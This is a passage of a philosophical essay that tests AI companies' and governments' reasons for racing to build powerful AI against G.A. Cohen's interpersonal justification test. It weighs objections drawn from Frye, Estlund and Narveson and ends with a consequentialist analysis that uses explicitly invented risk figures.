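Rival states most resemble the gnomes. Cohen quotes Rawls's view that support for the difference principle depends on a "sense of social cohesion and closeness" that nobody can expect among states. That seems right about sharing wealth, but people can give one another reasons without being close, as American and Soviet negotiators did during decades of talks about nuclear weapons. If two governments refuse to do even this, each can still plan around what it expects the other to do, as British ministers did with the bankers, and they learn little from failing the test.

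A government that takes this position should apply it consistently. Cohen remarks that rich people who feel no duty to justify themselves to the poor often appeal to community when the poor become militant. He jokes that they may think one person can be in community with another without the reverse being true. A government is similarly inconsistent if it demands that a rival explain its reckless AI programme but, when asked about its own, replies that national security is nobody else's business.

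Competing companies have more in common than rival states, since many of them are subject to the same laws and hire one another's staff. Even so, a baker doesn't owe the baker across the street an explanation for opening a shop, and OpenAI doesn't owe Google one for trying to win its customers. But if OpenAI's models could kill people, they could kill Google's employees, who have as much right to an explanation of that danger as anyone else.

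The objection is weakest when applied to the people a developer puts at risk. The developer uses their roads, courts and electricity, and sells them its products. Many AI companies also say they are building AI for the benefit of humanity, so they can't easily deny that people are entitled to ask what they are doing.

Some of the people at risk live in countries where the company has no office and sells nothing. But a factory that lets poison into a river owes an explanation to the people downstream, even if they live across a border. They can ask for one because the factory is endangering them, whether or not they share a community with its owners.

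This goes beyond Cohen, who ties the demand for justification to community, but other philosophers provide some support for it. Anderson (2010), in *Cohen, Justice, and Interpersonal Justification*, argues that interpersonal justification is central to contractualism, the family of theories on which people must be able to justify moral principles to one another. Vrousalis cites her for a reading of the test on which all moral claims are, by their nature, addressed by one person to another. If she is right, a woman in Peru can ask a company in San Francisco what entitles it to risk her life, without first showing that they belong to the same community.

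Holbo has a different worry about community, which is that Cohen may be holding society to standards suited to a seminar, since no set of principles will ever win everyone's agreement. But Cohen allows that members of a community may sometimes break its norm of justification. The woman in Peru also doesn't need the company to share her theory of justice. She and the company's managers presumably already agree that people shouldn't risk others' lives for a bad reason, so they can argue about whether the company's reason is good enough.

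### Three defences of incentives

Several philosophers reject Cohen's use of the test, even if they accept the test itself. Anderson argues that his criticism of Rawls relies on a premise that people couldn't justify to one another, namely that accidental inequalities are unjust. Vrousalis thinks she is mistaken, because Cohen was arguing from Rawls's own principles. This dispute doesn't affect the race argument, since people can object to being put in danger without a theory of equality. Other criticisms might still apply when the test is used against the racer, and they would help the racer if they did.

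#### Frye on demands and offers

Frye (2017) argues in *Incentives, Offers, and Community* that Cohen overlooks the difference between incentives that people demand and incentives that others offer them. One surgeon might threaten to cut her hours unless the hospital doubles her pay. Another might be content with her hours and salary when the hospital offers her double pay to work on Saturdays. Only the first surgeon seems much like a kidnapper. Frye claims that offered incentives promote the ideal of society as a cooperative venture for mutual advantage.

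An investor's offer to a racer can't replace the consent of the people his work endangers. The racer could say that he, too, only accepted an offer, since investors wanted powerful AI and offered him billions of dollars to build it, and he never threatened anybody. This may be an accurate history of many AI companies, but the advantage is mutual only between the company and its investors. Two neighbours who split the cost of a firework display are cooperating, and both may enjoy it, but the man next door with the thatched roof hasn't agreed to the risk.

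Frye's distinction is more useful when applied to payments to *stop* racing. A government might offer to compensate AI companies for the profits they would lose during a pause, or America might offer China a share of the benefits of AI in return for restraint. Accepting such an offer is cooperation and nothing to be ashamed of, but a company that says "Pay us or we will build it" is making a demand and sounds much like the kidnapper. In practice the two could be hard to tell apart, because once governments were known to pay for pauses, a company could make itself look dangerous and wait for an offer.

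#### Estlund on brothers, mothers and gardens

Cohen allows people to pursue their own interests within reason. Estlund (1998), in *Liberalism, Equality, and Fraternity in Cohen's Critique of Rawls*, argues that Cohen must then also allow them to pursue less selfish aims that have the same effect. Estlund imagines two brothers who share the family home. Paul enjoys running a small restaurant and earns about $30,000 a year. Peter keeps house, which he finds a burden, and would like to be a musician. Paul dreams of being a doctor in a poor area, and if he had only himself to consider, he would do it for about what he earns now. But he won't do it for less than $100,000, because Peter could pursue music only if Paul earned that much.

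The poor therefore get their doctor only if Paul becomes much richer than they are, and Paul himself makes this true. Yet he could explain himself to a patient without embarrassment. He thinks it would be unfair to pursue a second dream while his brother, whose work has supported them both, never got to pursue his first. Estlund adds others with similar reasons, such as Carl, who will take the more productive job only if it pays for his mother to be looked after in her own home. Estlund argues that if enough people have aims like these, even a society that cares about its poorest members will need unequal pay.

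People in AI have such aims. An engineer may be supporting her parents, and a founder may hope that AI will cure the disease that is killing his sister. These reasons are a good answer to anyone who thinks all racers are greedy. They may also justify an engineer whose own work adds very little to the danger, but they are much less likely to justify the company.

Estlund's permissions limit what people must do to help the worst off, and he leaves open whether morality in general has similar limits. Paul's patients are no worse off than if he had stayed in his restaurant, whereas the racer endangers people who would otherwise have been safer. Carl's concern for his mother permits him to turn down a job, but not to drive past a school at ninety miles an hour to reach her house.

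Another of Estlund's examples supports this. If a man carelessly drives over his rich neighbour's prize garden, he owes it to the neighbour to repair it, even if he could spend the time writing free educational software for people who may not be rich. The duty to repair the damage comes before the worthy project. Likewise, a founder who hopes to cure diseases would first have to deal with any damage he does along the way. If the damage would be irreparable, he has even more reason to avoid it.

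#### Narveson on leaving people alone

Narveson saw the weakness in the incentive argument before Cohen did. In 1978 he published a short dialogue, which Cohen quotes in his book, between a Well-Off man and a Worse-Off man. Well-Off says he believes in equality, and Worse-Off asks why he won't work as hard without extra pay. Well-Off replies, "I guess that's just the way I'm built," and soon admits that he doesn't care much about justice.

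Narveson draws the opposite conclusion from Cohen. In *Cohen on Rawls on Incentives and Equality* (Narveson, 2012), he argues that we should give up the idea that justice requires equality. In his view, people have an equal right to liberty, including the liberty to hold out for whatever others will freely pay them. Well-Off needs no excuse for holding out, because he never owed Worse-Off his labour. Narveson also finds Cohen's appeal to community puzzling, and doubts that the poor expect as much of themselves as Cohen expects of the well-off. He notes that many poor people buy lottery tickets, but few who win give the money away.

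If this defence applied to a racer, he could say that he is using his own talents and his investors' money, and needn't justify himself to anyone. But Narveson defends only exchanges that don't "literally injure third parties", and his rules forbid violence and fraud. He distinguishes injuring people from outcompeting them. When Wal-Mart comes to town and a local shop closes, the shop's employees lose their jobs, but Wal-Mart hasn't hurt them the way brigands would by burning down their houses.

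An AI company can use this distinction to defend itself against translators or programmers who lose work to its models, but not against people who might die because a model helped a terrorist make a virus or because the company lost control of what it had built. Those deaths would be injuries, and a libertarian like Narveson thinks the state may use force to prevent injuries.

A racer could reply that he has only created a *risk* of injury, as every driver does, and that nobody bans driving. How much risk one person may impose on another is a hard question for libertarians, because a rule against all risk would forbid almost everything. But drivers carry insurance, and most of the people they endanger also drive or ride in cars, while no insurer could compensate anyone for human extinction. Narveson's view also makes it harder for the racer to argue that the cures AI might bring offset the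 deaths it might cause. Narveson thinks that failing to help people doesn't injure them, so on his view a company that slowed down would injure nobody, even if the cures came later.

### If only the outcome matters

A consequentialist may think that failing the test is irrelevant. She wants to know which choice has the best expected outcome, and that doesn't depend on whether a chief executive would be embarrassed to explain himself. Glover similarly criticizes people who care too much about keeping their hands clean. If a company would lower the risk of catastrophe by building, the consequentialist will want it to build, even if the company is largely to blame for the risk.

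Cohen could accept some of this. Vrousalis argues that Cohen judged justice mainly by outcomes and community mainly by people's motives. On this reading, a policy could have the best available outcome and still show a lack of community. A consequentialist can reply that a lack of community is one more bad thing to weigh, and a small one compared with a greater chance of extinction.

She could still use the test to check whether she has considered every outcome. Suppose that a legislature is deciding whether to limit the training of powerful models. The companies warn that if it does, they will move abroad, where rules are looser. With invented numbers, the risks might be these:

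| What happens | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| No limit, and the companies race at home | 12% |
| A limit, and the companies move abroad and race there | 14% |
| A limit, and the companies stay and obey it | 8% |

Like the manager who says she will work less if her taxes rise, the companies leave out the best row, the last one, because they say they won't choose it. That row is easy to overlook when an economist presents their argument, but when the companies' own lawyers present it, somebody is likely to ask why the companies wouldn't just obey the limit.

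Let *p* be the chance that the companies would obey. The expected risk with a limit is 8*p* + 14(1 − *p*), or 14 − 6*p* percent, which is below 12 percent when *p* is more than one third. The limit raises the risk to 12.8 percent if *p* is 20 percent, and lowers it to 11 percent if *p* is 50 percent. So the consequentialist needs to know *p*, which the companies largely determine. She can ask whether they are bluffing and look for ways to raise *p*, such as a ban on moving the most powerful models out of the country.

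She should also consider what companies would learn from the vote. Paying one kidnapper may encourage others. Similarly, if the legislature rejects every limit that companies threaten to escape, they have a reason to make escape easier, perhaps by building data centres abroad before the next vote. The 14 percent in the second row would then become more likely because the legislature had treated it as inevitable.

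A careful consequentialist could work all this out without imagining anyone's speech. She would list every option, including those the companies would rather not discuss, and ask who controls each probability. The test is useful to her mainly because people often leave out options when they gain by doing so. If she found that the companies really would move abroad whatever the legislature did, she would vote against the limit, because the risk would be 12 percent without it and 14 percent with it.
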